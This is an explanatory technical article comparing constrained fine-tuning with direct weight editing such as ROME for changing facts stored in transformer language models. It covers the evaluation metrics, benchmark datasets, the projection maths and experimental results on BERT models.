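# Constrained fine-tuning for changing facts stored in transformer models, compared with direct weight editing

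## What it means to change a fact inside a transformer

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model so that it gives a new answer to a factual question while its other answers stay the same. It changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, rather than the prompt or an external database. One approach, constrained fine-tuning, trains the model a little further on the new fact and limits how far the weights may move. The other, direct weight editing, picks a location in the network and computes the weight change that stores the new fact there. The best-known direct editing method is ROME (Rank-One Model Editing).

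### Weights, training and the parts of a transformer

A language model takes a text $x$ and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of one. Which probabilities come out depends on the weights, written together as $\theta$. During training, a loss $L(x;\theta)$ measures how badly the model did on an example. The usual loss is $-\log P(\text{right token})$, which is close to zero when the right token had a probability near one and grows without limit as that probability falls. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step therefore moves every weight a little the other way:

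$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(x;\theta)$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is the same procedure, started from the pretrained weights and run on a smaller set of chosen examples. Nothing in the formula refers to texts outside that set, and much of the trouble with editing comes from there.

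A transformer is a stack of blocks. At each token position the network carries a vector, the hidden state, and each block adds two further vectors to it. In the notation of Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, the paper that introduced ROME, the state at position $i$ after block $l$ is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where the last term takes two steps to compute:

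$$k = \sigma(W_{fc}\,n), \qquad m = W_{proj}\,k$$

The first addition, $a$, comes from attention, which brings in information from the hidden states at other positions. This is how the state at "Needle" comes to reflect the preceding word, "Space". The second, $m$, comes from the MLP layer, which works on one position at a time. Its input, $n$, is the sum of $a$ and the incoming hidden state, normalised to a standard scale. The first matrix, $W_{fc}$, expands $n$, and a simple nonlinear function, $\sigma$, turns the result into $k$. The second matrix, $W_{proj}$, called the down-projection, then maps $k$ to a vector of the same width as $n$. ROME changes this second matrix, and the fine-tuning methods that Meng and colleagues compared with ROME changed the same kind of matrix.

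Work on editing began with masked models such as BERT and then moved to left-to-right models such as GPT, and results on the first may not carry over to the second. Training a masked model blanks out a word and has the network fill it in, and attention can draw on the words on both sides of the blank. In a left-to-right model, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions, and the network predicts what comes next. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) reported the first experiments with constrained fine-tuning for editing facts, using BERT and its relatives. One of its training sentences describes Natalie Lowe as a professional dancer from (blank) who has ballroom dancing expertise. GPT could not use the words after the blank, so a prompt for GPT has to put the missing object last, as in "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The models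 also differ in size. BERT-Base has 12 blocks and 110 million weights, while GPT-2 XL, the main model in the ROME paper, has 48 blocks and 1.5 billion weights.

### The task

The literature writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object. Zhu and colleagues state the task for a whole collection of facts. A model with weights $\theta_0$ has memorised a set of facts $\mathcal{F}$. Someone wants to replace a subset $\mathcal{S}$ of them with new facts $\mathcal{M}$. The result should be a model with weights $\theta^{new}$ that stores

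$$\mathcal{F}' = (\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \cup \mathcal{M}$$

that is, everything in $\mathcal{F}$ except $\mathcal{S}$, plus the new facts.

Their example is the marathon world record. A model trained by 2020 may complete "The marathon world record is held by" with Eliud Kipchoge, an answer that needs replacing once another athlete breaks the record. Kelvin Kiptum did so in Chicago in October 2023, running 2:00:35, and in July 2026 World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026) confirmed Sabastian Sawe's 1:59:30 from that April's London Marathon as the new men's record. Here $\mathcal{S}$ holds one triple with Kipchoge as its object, and $\mathcal{M}$ holds the same triple with Sawe instead. Everything else the model has memorised about running, Kenya or Kipchoge's career belongs to $\mathcal{F} \setminus \mathcal{S}$ and should stay unchanged.

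Changing a fact in an ordinary database means changing one entry. Zhu and colleagues give several reasons for wanting it to be as easy in a transformer. Facts go stale, as when a player changes teams. A model may have memorised private information that its owner needs to overwrite. Training text also contains social biases, which developers may want to remove. Stale facts and private information fit the format of a triple reasonably well, but a bias is seldom a single triple with a wrong object. Because the standard tests consist of triples, success on them is much weaker evidence that a method can remove bias than that it can update facts.

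Changing a handful of facts rarely justifies correcting the training data and training again. Someone would have to find every passage in a vast unstructured corpus that states or implies the old facts, and then pay for the training. Zhu and colleagues add that retraining treats a new fact like any other, so we should expect the model to get it right only about as often as it gets facts right in general. Their BERT-Base model, even after fine-tuning on the facts in question, answered 50.5% of them correctly. When they then trained it on random samples from the corrected set, it also got roughly 50% of the changed facts right, which is presumably too low for someone who asks for a specific correction.

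Fine-tuning on the new facts alone takes little compute and does install them, but it can damage the model's other knowledge. Each weight contributes to many answers, and the loss on the new facts contains no term for the old ones, so gradient steps will slightly improve the score on the new facts even when this erases a large amount of old knowledge. Losing earlier knowledge through training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on changed facts without constraints, accuracy was high on those facts and almost zero on the rest.

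Forgetting is an old problem in continual learning, the study of models that learn one task after another. Editing adds another difficulty, because the new fact contradicts something the model has already memorised. The model must not only store "Sawe" but also produce it instead of "Kipchoge" whenever the question comes up. The two kinds of method also start from different views of where the model stores the old answer. Zhu and colleagues assume that each fact is spread over many weights. Meng and colleagues argue that recall of a fact depends heavily on MLP layers in the middle of the network, which would make a small, targeted change sensible.

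### Efficacy, generalisation and specificity

Nearly every comparison of editing methods uses the same three measures. For a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, four prompts are enough to show what each one tests.

| Prompt | Kind of prompt | Answer wanted after the edit | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Space Needle is located in the city of | the edit prompt | Paris | efficacy |
| The Space Needle is in downtown | a rewording | Paris | generalisation |
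| Pike Place Market is located in the city of | a neighbouring fact | Seattle, as before | specificity |
| What continent is Della Pia Glacier found on? | an unrelated fact | Antarctica, as before | specificity |

Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation is how often it gives the new answer to rewordings of that prompt. Specificity is how far answers about other facts stay the same. Here, a neighbouring fact is one about another subject with the same relation and the same old object, such as the fact that Pike Place Market is also in Seattle. Many papers use other names for these measures. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) calls the three reliability, generalizability and locality, and *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) calls generalisation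 "generality".

The formulas vary more than the names do, and a reader who compares percentages across papers can easily go wrong. The strict version of efficacy counts an edit as a success only if the new object is the model's top answer. Over a set of edit prompts $X$, with $f^*$ the edited model and $o_q^*$ the new object for prompt $q$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{q \in X} \mathbb{I}\left(f^*(q) = o_q^*\right)$$

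where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the equality holds and 0 if not. Meng and colleagues use a looser test on their own dataset, CounterFact. There an edit succeeds if the new object $o^*$ becomes more probable than the true one $o^c$, or $P[o^*] > P[o^c]$. A model that gave Paris 2%, Seattle 1% and some third city 60% would pass. For neighbouring facts they reverse the inequality. Under this test the scale does not run from 0 to 100 in practice: GPT-2 XL with no edit at all already scores 22.2% on efficacy, because the false object sometimes happens to outrank the true one, and 78.1% on specificity.

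Some researchers measure specificity by whether the edited model gives the same answer as the original model, right or wrong, while others measure it by whether the answer is correct. On the unrelated questions that Meng and colleagues took from the zsRE dataset, unedited GPT-2 XL was correct only 24.2% of the time, so an edited model that scores 24% there has probably lost nothing.

Zhu and colleagues wrote before these conventions settled, and they report only accuracy on the modified facts and accuracy on the unmodified ones. Their test questions are worded differently from their training examples, so the first measure is closer to generalisation than to efficacy.

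### Why the three aims conflict

Efficacy, generalisation and specificity are each easy to achieve alone. A model that answers "Paris" to every question has perfect efficacy and generalisation for this edit, but no specificity. An unedited model has perfect specificity if the standard is the original model's answers. A model that has only memorised the exact edit prompt scores well on efficacy and specificity but fails when the question is worded differently.

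Doing well on all three requires distinguishing the prompts the edit should affect from those it shouldn't, and the training example does not specify the difference. The prompt about Pike Place Market has the same ending as the edit prompt, while the rewording, "The Space Needle is in downtown", shares less of that ending. Yet the edit should change the model's answer to the rewording and not its answer about Pike Place Market. One training sentence is equally consistent with the rule "for the Space Needle, answer Paris" and the rule "after *is located in the city of*, answer Paris", and a gradient step will usually move the model somewhat toward both. Larger steps spread the new answer to more wordings of the question, but also to more subjects.

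The network's internal representations make this worse for neighbouring facts. Zhu and colleagues point out that when a model correctly fills a blank with the same object in two sentences, its internal vectors at the two blanks tend to be similar. They were discussing a method that overrides the model's answer whenever the vector at the blank is close to a stored one. Using this method to change Charles Darwin's birthplace from the UK to France is likely to change William Shakespeare's too. Meng and colleagues tested specificity on neighbouring subjects for much the same reason, since they expected an edit to spill over most readily onto subjects with similar representations.

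Newer methods shift the trade-off between generalisation and specificity but do not remove it. *KLOD* (2026), which introduces the editing method of the same name, made 3,000 edits one after another to models with 7 and 8 billion weights. Two recent fine-tuning methods it compared, LocFT-BF and OVERTONE, had high efficacy and generalisation but lost most of their specificity on CounterFact. KLOD had the highest specificity of the editing methods tested but lost a noticeable amount of generalisation.

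How a paper combines these measures into one score therefore matters quite a lot. Zhu and colleagues take the plain average of their two accuracies, so a model with every changed fact right and every other fact wrong still gets 50%. Meng and colleagues use the harmonic mean of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. Scores of 100, 100 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 70 but a harmonic mean of 25. Neither formula is the correct choice in general. Someone correcting one embarrassing error in a public chatbot, for example, might want to give specificity far more weight than either formula does.

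### The datasets

*T-REx* (Elsahar, Vougiouklis and colleagues, 2018) matched 11 million triples from Wikidata, a public database of facts, with the sentences of 3.09 million Wikipedia abstracts. Zhu and colleagues used a much smaller version with 34,039 facts and 41 relations, in which every object is a single token. They changed a fact by replacing its object with another from the data, such as replacing Sydney with a different birthplace for Natalie Lowe. They trained on Wikipedia sentences with the object blanked out and tested with a short template, such as "Natalie Lowe was born in".

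**zsRE** (zero-shot relation extraction) comes from *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* by Levy, Seo and colleagues (2017). They built the dataset to train systems that extract facts from text, not to test editing. They paid crowdworkers to write question templates for each relation, such as "Where did x study?", and collected 1,192 templates for 120 relations and over 30 million examples. The dataset is useful for testing generalisation because it has several questions for the same relation.

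Two different editing tests are called zsRE. Zhu and colleagues replaced true objects with false ones of the same type, for example changing the location of Della Pia Glacier from Antarctica to Asia. The version in the ROME paper uses true answers as targets, such as 1958 for the date of the Panzer 58 tank, and pairs each edit with one rewording and one unrelated question. The model may already partly favour a true answer, which makes the edit easier. The unrelated question is also a weak test for damage to other facts, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, because damage is most likely among neighbouring facts and a randomly drawn question will rarely be about one.

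Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to deal with both problems. Each of its 21,919 records contains a false fact that the model initially gives a low score compared with the true one, along with two rewordings and a set of prompts about neighbouring facts, normally ten. One record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara to Glasgow, and its neighbouring prompts test whether the model still places the Turkish Red Crescent and the Turkish Historical Society in Ankara. The records also contain openings for free text, such as "One can get to Gazi University's headquarters by navigating", which test whether the model mentions the new location without being asked for it directly.

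## How constrained fine-tuning works

To derive constrained fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues start with plain fine-tuning, add the constraint they would ideally want, and then replace it with one that takes far less computation to enforce.

### From plain fine-tuning to a limit on the weights

Training on a new fact requires sentences that treat it as true. Zhu and colleagues reuse the old training sentences and change only the right answer for the blank, for example from Sydney to London. The sentences don't have to come from the original training data, so anyone can write new ones for the purpose. Given $m$ such sentences, $x_1$ to $x_m$, covering all the new facts, plain fine-tuning looks for the weights with the lowest average loss on them:

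$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta),\qquad\text{where}\quad L_{\text{new}}(\theta)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}L(x_i;\theta) \tag{1}$$

The search starts from the original weights, $\theta_0$, but nothing in the formula keeps it near them.

The ideal problem adds a condition about everything else the model has memorised:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad L_{\text{old}}(\theta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)\le\delta \tag{2}$$

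Here $L_{\text{old}}$ is the average loss on sentences about the facts that should stay the same. The left side of the condition is the rise in this loss, and $\delta$ is the largest rise that the editor will accept.

Even this would not protect every old fact, because the condition limits only the average rise in loss. Suppose there are 10,000 such sentences and $\delta$ is 0.01. The total rise may then be as high as 100, so the loss could go up by 5 on each of 20 sentences. A rise of 5 divides the probability of the right answer by about 150, so the model could effectively lose those 20 answers and still satisfy the condition. If the loss decreases on some other sentences, the model could lose even more answers.

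Checking the condition takes a lot of computation because it means running the model on every sentence about unmodified facts. The T-REx training set has about 1.28 million sentences, and nearly all of them would be about unmodified facts when someone changes a few dozen facts. Training would also require the result, or a decent estimate of it, at every optimisation step. And someone correcting a fact in a large pretrained model usually has no list of the other facts the model stores.

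Zhu and colleagues therefore replace the limit on the loss with a limit on the weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad \lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta \tag{3}$$

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. The training problem no longer includes the old facts, so the computation required now depends only on the number of facts to be changed.

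The reason for limiting how far the weights move is that the loss is continuous, so a small change in the weights should cause only a small change in the loss on any given sentence. Continuity guarantees that some $\delta$ is small enough to protect the old facts, but the model may not be able to learn the new fact within that distance, and often no value of $\delta$ achieves both. When Zhu and colleagues trained the first block of a pretrained BERT-Base, raising $\delta$ from 0.001 to 0.004 increased accuracy on the changed facts from 16% to 71% but reduced it on the others from 28% to 18%.

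The substitution also changes what $\delta$ means. In equation 2 it is an amount of loss, and one can say in advance how much is tolerable. In equation 3 it is a distance between weights, and no simple formula converts one into the other. Zhu and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best average of accuracy on modified facts and accuracy on unmodified facts. Measuring accuracy on unmodified facts requires test questions about them, so the method needs at least a sample of these facts to choose $\delta$, even though it doesn't need them for training.

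### An optimiser step, then a projection

Zhu and colleagues solve equation 3 with projected gradient descent. Each round takes a normal training step and then, if the weights have left the allowed region, moves them to the nearest point inside it.

For the training step they use Adam, a standard optimiser that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. At step $t$ it computes the average gradient $g_t$ on a batch of sentences and updates two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

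$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Here $m_t$ is a running average and has nothing to do with the number of sentences, $m$. Both averages start at zero. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how quickly older gradients fade. Adam then proposes new weights, and the projection, $\Pi$, brings them back within the limit:

$$\tilde\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_t\,r_t\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t+c}},\qquad \theta_t=\Pi(\tilde\theta_t)$$

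where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $r_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}\,/\,(1-\beta_1^t)$ corrects for the two averages having started at zero.

The projection always measures distance from $\theta_0$, the weights before the edit, rather than from the previous step, so many small steps in one training run can't add up to a large change. But if a later edit uses the edited model as its starting point, distance is measured from the edited weights instead, and after a hundred such edits a weight could be as far as $100\delta$ from its original value.

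Zhu and colleagues tried two norms. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Its projection shrinks the whole change by a common factor whenever the change is too long:

$$\Pi_2(\theta)=\theta_0+(\theta-\theta_0)\,\min\left\{\frac{\delta}{\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert_2},\,1\right\}$$

The L∞ norm is the largest change in any single weight. Its projection deals with each weight separately and cuts off whatever exceeds $\delta$ in either direction:

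$$\Pi_\infty(\theta)=\theta_0+\min\{\max\{\theta-\theta_0,\,-\delta\},\,\delta\}$$

Suppose a model has three weights, $\delta$ is 0.002, and after an Adam step the weights differ from their original values by 0.004, −0.001 and 0.0005.

| | First weight | Second weight | Third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 0.004 | −0.001 | 0.0005 |
| After the L∞ projection | 0.002 | −0.001 | 0.0005 |
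| After the L2 projection | 0.0019 | −0.0005 | 0.0002 |

Under L∞, only the change to the first weight exceeds the limit, so the projection reduces that entry and leaves the others as they were, which alters the direction of the overall change. Under L2, the proposed change has length 0.00415, so the projection multiplies all three entries by 0.002/0.00415, or about 0.48. This preserves the direction, but one large entry causes all the others to shrink.

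Zhu and colleagues found that L∞ consistently gave more stable results, and it became the usual choice. They do not explain why, but it may matter that L2 limits only the total change, so a few weights can account for nearly all of it.

### How much a small limit allows

A limit of a few ten-thousandths per weight looks strict, but a single matrix contains a great many weights. In GPT-2 XL the down-projection matrix of one MLP layer measures 6400 by 1600, which makes 10.24 million weights. When Meng and colleagues applied constrained fine-tuning to this model as a comparison for ROME, they set the L∞ limit at 0.0005. If every weight moves by the full amount, the L2 distance is

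$$0.0005\times\sqrt{6400\times1600}=0.0005\times3200=1.6$$

An L2 limit of 1.6 would also allow this change, but it would let a single weight move by 1.6, or 3,200 times the L∞ limit, if the others stayed fixed. Values of $\delta$ under different norms are therefore not comparable. Even under L∞, the same $\delta$ allows a larger total change in a larger matrix.

In practice, the change can also come close to the maximum of 1.6. On the first step, Adam's formula reduces to the gradient divided by its absolute value (ignoring $c$), so every weight whose gradient isn't vanishingly small moves by almost exactly the learning rate. Meng and colleagues set both the learning rate and the limit at 0.0005, so by this arithmetic nearly all the weights in the matrix reach the edge of the allowed region after one step. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, they kept the learning rate and set the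 limit at 0.00005, so the first step is ten times the limit and the projection cuts it back. Later steps can still pull individual weights away from the edge, but most weights have already moved as far as they may, so much of what training can still change is the direction in which each one moves.

### Why equal moves can do unequal damage

Equation 3 treats weight changes in all directions alike, although some directions are much riskier than others. Zhu and colleagues show in an appendix what a better constraint would measure.

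Write the change as $\Delta=\theta-\theta_0$. For a small change, the rise in the average loss on the unmodified facts is approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0+\Delta)-L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)\approx \nabla L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If training has already brought the loss on these facts to a minimum, the gradient there is zero and the first term vanishes. The constraint in equation 2 then becomes

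$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta\le\delta$$

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 for one weight and 0.01 for another, and each weight moves by 0.01 on its own. The first move raises the loss by $\tfrac12\times100\times0.01^2=0.005$. The second raises it by $\tfrac12\times0.01\times0.01^2=0.0000005$, which is ten thousand times less. Both moves have length 0.01 under L2 and L∞, so any limit in equation 3 tight enough to forbid the first also forbids the second, even though the second weight could move a hundred times as far as the first for the same increase in loss.

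Weights can also interact. Suppose two weights each have a curvature of 100, and the off-diagonal entry in $H$ linking them is −100. If both rise by 0.01, their effects cancel and the loss stays the same, to this approximation. If one rises by 0.01 and the other falls by 0.01, the loss rises by 0.02. Both changes are again the same size under either norm.

With the usual training loss, Zhu and colleagues identify $H$ with the Fisher information, a matrix that one can estimate from the gradients on individual examples. A constraint based on this matrix would let weights move freely if the old facts barely depend on them. The full matrix for BERT-Base's 110 million weights would have about 12 quadrillion entries, so the constraint would have to use an approximation. Zhu and colleagues tried one computed on batches of 128 examples, and it did not beat the plain L∞ limit.

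That result is weak evidence about whether the curvature idea works. The Fisher information averages the squares of individual gradients. Averaging the gradients of 128 examples before squaring them loses whatever cancels between them. (If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 for some weight, the average square is 1, but the square of the average is 0.) This was probably the problem, since Zhu and colleagues mention that the computation is hard to run on many examples in parallel. They left a proper test to later work. CrispEdit, a later editing method, also uses curvature.

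The argument also assumes that editing starts at a minimum of the loss on the old facts. This is plausible after fine-tuning on those facts, which Zhu and colleagues usually did before editing, but less plausible for a model straight from pretraining. Their pretrained BERT-Base answered only 28.85% of the questions correctly and improved considerably with more training, so its loss on those facts was evidently not at a minimum. The gradient term then remains, and some weight changes could even improve the old answers.

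### Training one block and mixing in old facts

A limit on the weights can be combined with other restraints. Zhu and colleagues often trained a single transformer block and froze the rest of the model, and they report that this worked better than training the whole model under the same kind of limit. This isn't possible with ALBERT, one of the models they tested, because all its blocks share one set of weights.

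At a fixed $\delta$, training one block is a stricter version of training them all. With twelve equal blocks and an L∞ limit, one block alone can move only about 29% as far in L2 distance as all twelve together. But the best $\delta$ may differ between the two cases. If one block has a larger $\delta$, its weights can reach values that whole-model training, under its tighter limit, cannot. Zhu and colleagues therefore describe the two as searching very different sets of models, neither of which contains the other.

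Another obvious remedy for forgetting is to keep showing the model the old facts. The training problem then has a second term, the average loss on the old facts:

$$\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+L_{\text{old}}(\theta)\quad\text{such that}\quad\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert\le\delta$$

In a test with 512 changed facts, each batch contained 128 sentences about changed facts and 128 about unmodified ones. Training ran for ten epochs of 112 batches, with each epoch covering all the sentences about changed facts once. The model therefore saw each of those sentences ten times, but it saw only about 10% of the sentences about unmodified facts. In preliminary experiments, mixed batches did not prevent catastrophic forgetting without a limit on the weights. Combining mixed batches with the limit helped only slightly at best, and for some blocks it made the results worse.

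Zhu and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance in training, which repeats the changed facts many times but never includes most of the old ones. A larger share of old facts in each batch would reduce this bias, but the model might then learn the new facts less well. Mixing in old facts also again requires sentences about them, which training with equation 3 did not need.

### FT, FT+L, FT-L and FT-M

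Later comparisons seldom test this exact method. Zhu and colleagues published no code, according to *Neighboring Perturbations of Knowledge Editing on Large Language Models* (2024), so that paper used the re-implementation by Meng and colleagues. It differs from the original in several ways, and the versions in later software libraries have further differences.

Meng and colleagues tested two forms of fine-tuning. **FT** trains one down-projection matrix with no limit on the weights. It minimises $-\log P[o^*\mid p]$, the loss on the new object after the edit prompt, and stops once this falls to 0.03, which corresponds to a probability of about 97% for the new object. They searched over layers and chose layer 1 for GPT-2 XL and layer 21 for GPT-J. **FT+L** adds the L∞ limit and, after each step, resets any weight that exceeds it. For this method they chose layer 0 in both models and picked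 the limit from three candidates using 50 CounterFact records, which is a fairly light search for such a sensitive setting.

Early stopping also limits how far FT moves the weights. The tuning runs had at most 25 steps, so a weight that moved the same way at every step would end up roughly 0.0125 from its starting value, which is 25 times the FT+L limit for GPT-2 XL.

FT+L trains one matrix, whereas the original method of Zhu and colleagues trained at least a whole block, including attention. FT+L also edits one fact at a time and learns it from a single prompt. The original experiments changed at least 32 facts together, using Wikipedia sentences or several differently worded questions. Training on several wordings gives the model some information about what sentences expressing the same fact have in common, so the difference in wordings could easily affect generalisation.

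**FT-L** is the later name for the constrained version, and **FT-M** is a variant with a different loss. Both are common in papers that use EasyEdit, the open-source editing library that Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) presented in *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*. According to the library's notes for 1 March 2024, FT-M trains one MLP layer using the loss on the target answer, with the original text masked, and is better than the FT-L implementation from ROME. Masking means that the model still receives the prompt as input, but its predictions of the prompt's words don't count toward the loss.

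The important difference between FT-L and FT-M is which tokens count towards the loss. Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, describe FT-L as using only "the final prediction token", while FT-M uses every token of the answer. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, say more specifically that FT-L learns only from the last token of the answer. If the new answer is "New York City" and each word is one token, a loss on the last token alone trains the model to produce "City" but not to start with "New". For a one-token answer, the two losses are the same. The formula in the ROME paper refers to the whole object and does not show this restriction.

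| Name | Weights trained | Tokens in the loss | Limit on the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method of Zhu and colleagues | One block or the whole model | The blanked-out object | L2 or, usually, L∞ |
| FT, in the ROME paper | Down-projection of one layer | The new object | None |
| FT+L, in the ROME paper | Down-projection of layer 0 | The new object | L∞: 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL, 0.00005 for GPT-J |
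| FT-L, in later papers | MLP weights of one layer | One token | L∞ by description |
| FT-M | MLP weights of one layer, often only the down-projection | Every token of the answer | Usually none mentioned |

The layer trained also varies. Yang and colleagues say that FT-L trains the layer identified by causal tracing, the procedure Meng and colleagues used to choose where ROME edits the model. Causal tracing points to the middle of the network, whereas the FT+L of the ROME paper trained the first layer. For FT-M, *Identifying Knowledge Editing Types in Large Language Models* (2024) mostly follows EasyEdit's settings. It trains the down-projection of layer 21 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for at most 25 steps with a learning rate of 0.0005, and it lists no limit on the weights.

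The label "FT" on its own is the least reliable. In the original paper it means the training on unmodified facts that precedes editing, in the ROME paper it means unconstrained editing, and in *Neighboring Perturbations* and *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) it means constrained editing. The experiments in the last two papers used EasyEdit, where users can switch the constraint off. One user, haoyuwangwhy, posted "FT" settings for Llama-2-7B-chat with the norm constraint set to false. A paper's description of FT as constrained is therefore weak evidence that the constraint was on during a given run, unless the paper also gives the constraint's value.

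Some papers also describe the limit as a regularisation term added to the loss, which would be a different method. Such a term penalises large changes but allows them if they reduce the loss on the new fact enough, whereas projection prevents any change beyond the limit. Zhu et al. and Meng et al. both used projection.

These distinctions affect how to interpret fine-tuning's poor results. In tests by Yang and colleagues, FT-L installed fewer than 1% of the new facts in each of three models, while FT-M installed at least 41%. They attribute FT-L's failure to its one-token loss, which is plausible. But if FT-M ran without a limit on the weights, as its usual description suggests, the comparison can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the limit. Papers often cite Zhu and colleagues as the source of FT-L, but their method used the full object in its loss and updated more than a single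 MLP layer's weights, so FT-L's near-zero score is not much evidence against their method.

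## The first experiments, on BERT models

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on four models that fill in blanks: BERT-Base, BERT-Large (340 million weights), ALBERT-XXLarge (235 million weights), and FaE. FaE adds an explicit memory of fact triples to BERT-Base, which makes it larger than BERT-Large.

Most of the experiments began with ordinary training on the original facts. This raised BERT-Base's accuracy on T-REx from 28.85% to 50.50%, so the model stored more facts that later changes could damage. Zhu and colleagues then changed between 32 and 2,048 facts. They drew each new object at random from the objects that occur with the same relation, favoring common ones.

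On both datasets, the test questions were worded differently from the training examples. For zsRE, Zhu and colleagues split the questions about a fact between training and testing, and counted an answer as correct only if every token matched.

They chose δ to maximise the mean of the two accuracies. With 32 changed facts and 34,007 others, this mean gives one changed fact the same weight as about 1,060 unmodified ones. It can therefore favour a setting that damages many unmodified facts to get a few more edits right. Zhu and colleagues mention no separate validation set. If they chose δ on the same questions they used for the reported results, the best results are probably slightly too high.

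### Forgetting with and without the limit

The table gives results for BERT-Base after it learned the original T-REx facts and was then trained on 32 changed ones. Blocks are numbered from 0 to 11.

| Training on the changed facts | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on unmodified facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.50% |
| Block 0, no limit | 77.50% | 0.37% |
| Block 5, no limit | 77.50% | 15.09% |
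| Block 11, no limit | 82.50% | 1.12% |
| Block 11, L∞ limit | 77.84% | 43.40% |

Without a limit on the weights, training block 11 on 32 facts erased nearly everything the model had learned about the other 34,007. The limit prevented most of this loss and lowered accuracy on the changed facts by less than 5 points, or between one and two facts out of 32. This is good evidence that a simple limit on the weights reduces forgetting, at least in this setting.

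The remaining damage is large. Accuracy fell from 50.50% to 43.40%, a net loss of roughly 2,400 correct answers, while the model learned about 25 new ones. Someone who wanted to correct 25 facts in a working system would probably not accept this loss.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the unconstrained training on a BERT-Base with random weights, which provides a baseline for the accuracy on changed facts. Although this model had never learned any language, it still got about 20% of the changed facts right. They don't explain why, but a model can presumably get some answers right by learning which new objects are common in the training sentences. An accuracy of 78% is far above that baseline, but a model that scores 15% or 20% might have learned very few individual facts.

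The next results show the effect of δ for block 0 of pretrained BERT-Base, again with 32 changed facts but without the preliminary training on T-REx.

| δ | Changed facts | Unmodified facts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | – | 28.85% | – |
| 0.001 | 15.63% | 27.78% | 21.7% |
| 0.002 | 58.13% | 23.51% | 40.8% |
| 0.004 | 71.25% | 17.69% | 44.5% |
| No limit | 75.00% | 0.30% | 37.7% |

The mean is highest at 0.004, so Zhu and colleagues report this setting as the best. (Their summary prints the mean as 47.47%, but 71.25 and 17.69 average to 44.47.) Going from 0.002 to 0.004 gains about four of the 32 changed facts but loses nearly 2,000 of the others. If we counted facts instead of averaging the two percentages, we would choose 0.002 over 0.004, and 0.001 over either. Making no edits would score even better by that count, which suggests that neither scoring method measures what an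 editor wants.

The model's starting point also matters. At its best setting, the pretrained model lost 39% of the answers it had been getting right, while the model with preliminary training lost only 14%. The two runs trained different blocks, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. But people who edit a general-purpose model usually start from something more like the pretrained model.

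The other models differed mainly in how much they forgot. These are the best reported results for 32 changed facts, all after preliminary training.

| Model | Weights trained | Changed facts | Unmodified facts, before and after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Block 11 | 77.84% | 50.50% → 43.40% | 7.10 |
| BERT-Large | Block 23 | 72.80% | 51.39% → 44.70% | 6.69 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | All | 75.42% | 47.96% → 25.56% | 22.40 |
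| FaE | Weights linking memory and transformer | 75.00% | 60.38% → 57.38% | 3.00 |

BERT-Large has three times as many weights as BERT-Base but was not clearly easier to edit. ALBERT lost almost half of its correct answers. Its blocks share their weights, so any change affects every block, which may be why the damage was so much greater.

### Changing 512 facts

The limit protected much less when there were more facts to change. Zhu and colleagues report the following results for BERT-Base with 512 changed facts, again starting from 50.50%. The mixed runs also trained on sentences about unmodified facts.

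| Block trained | Training sentences | Changed facts | Unmodified facts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changed facts only | 72.85% | 21.06% | 47.0% |
| 0 | Mixed | 73.31% | 18.51% | 45.9% |
| 5 | Changed facts only | 71.09% | 16.19% | 43.6% |
| 5 | Mixed | 76.04% | 8.73% | 42.4% |
| 11 | Changed facts only | 69.86% | 14.71% | 42.3% |
| 11 | Mixed | 70.64% | 15.30% | 43.0% |

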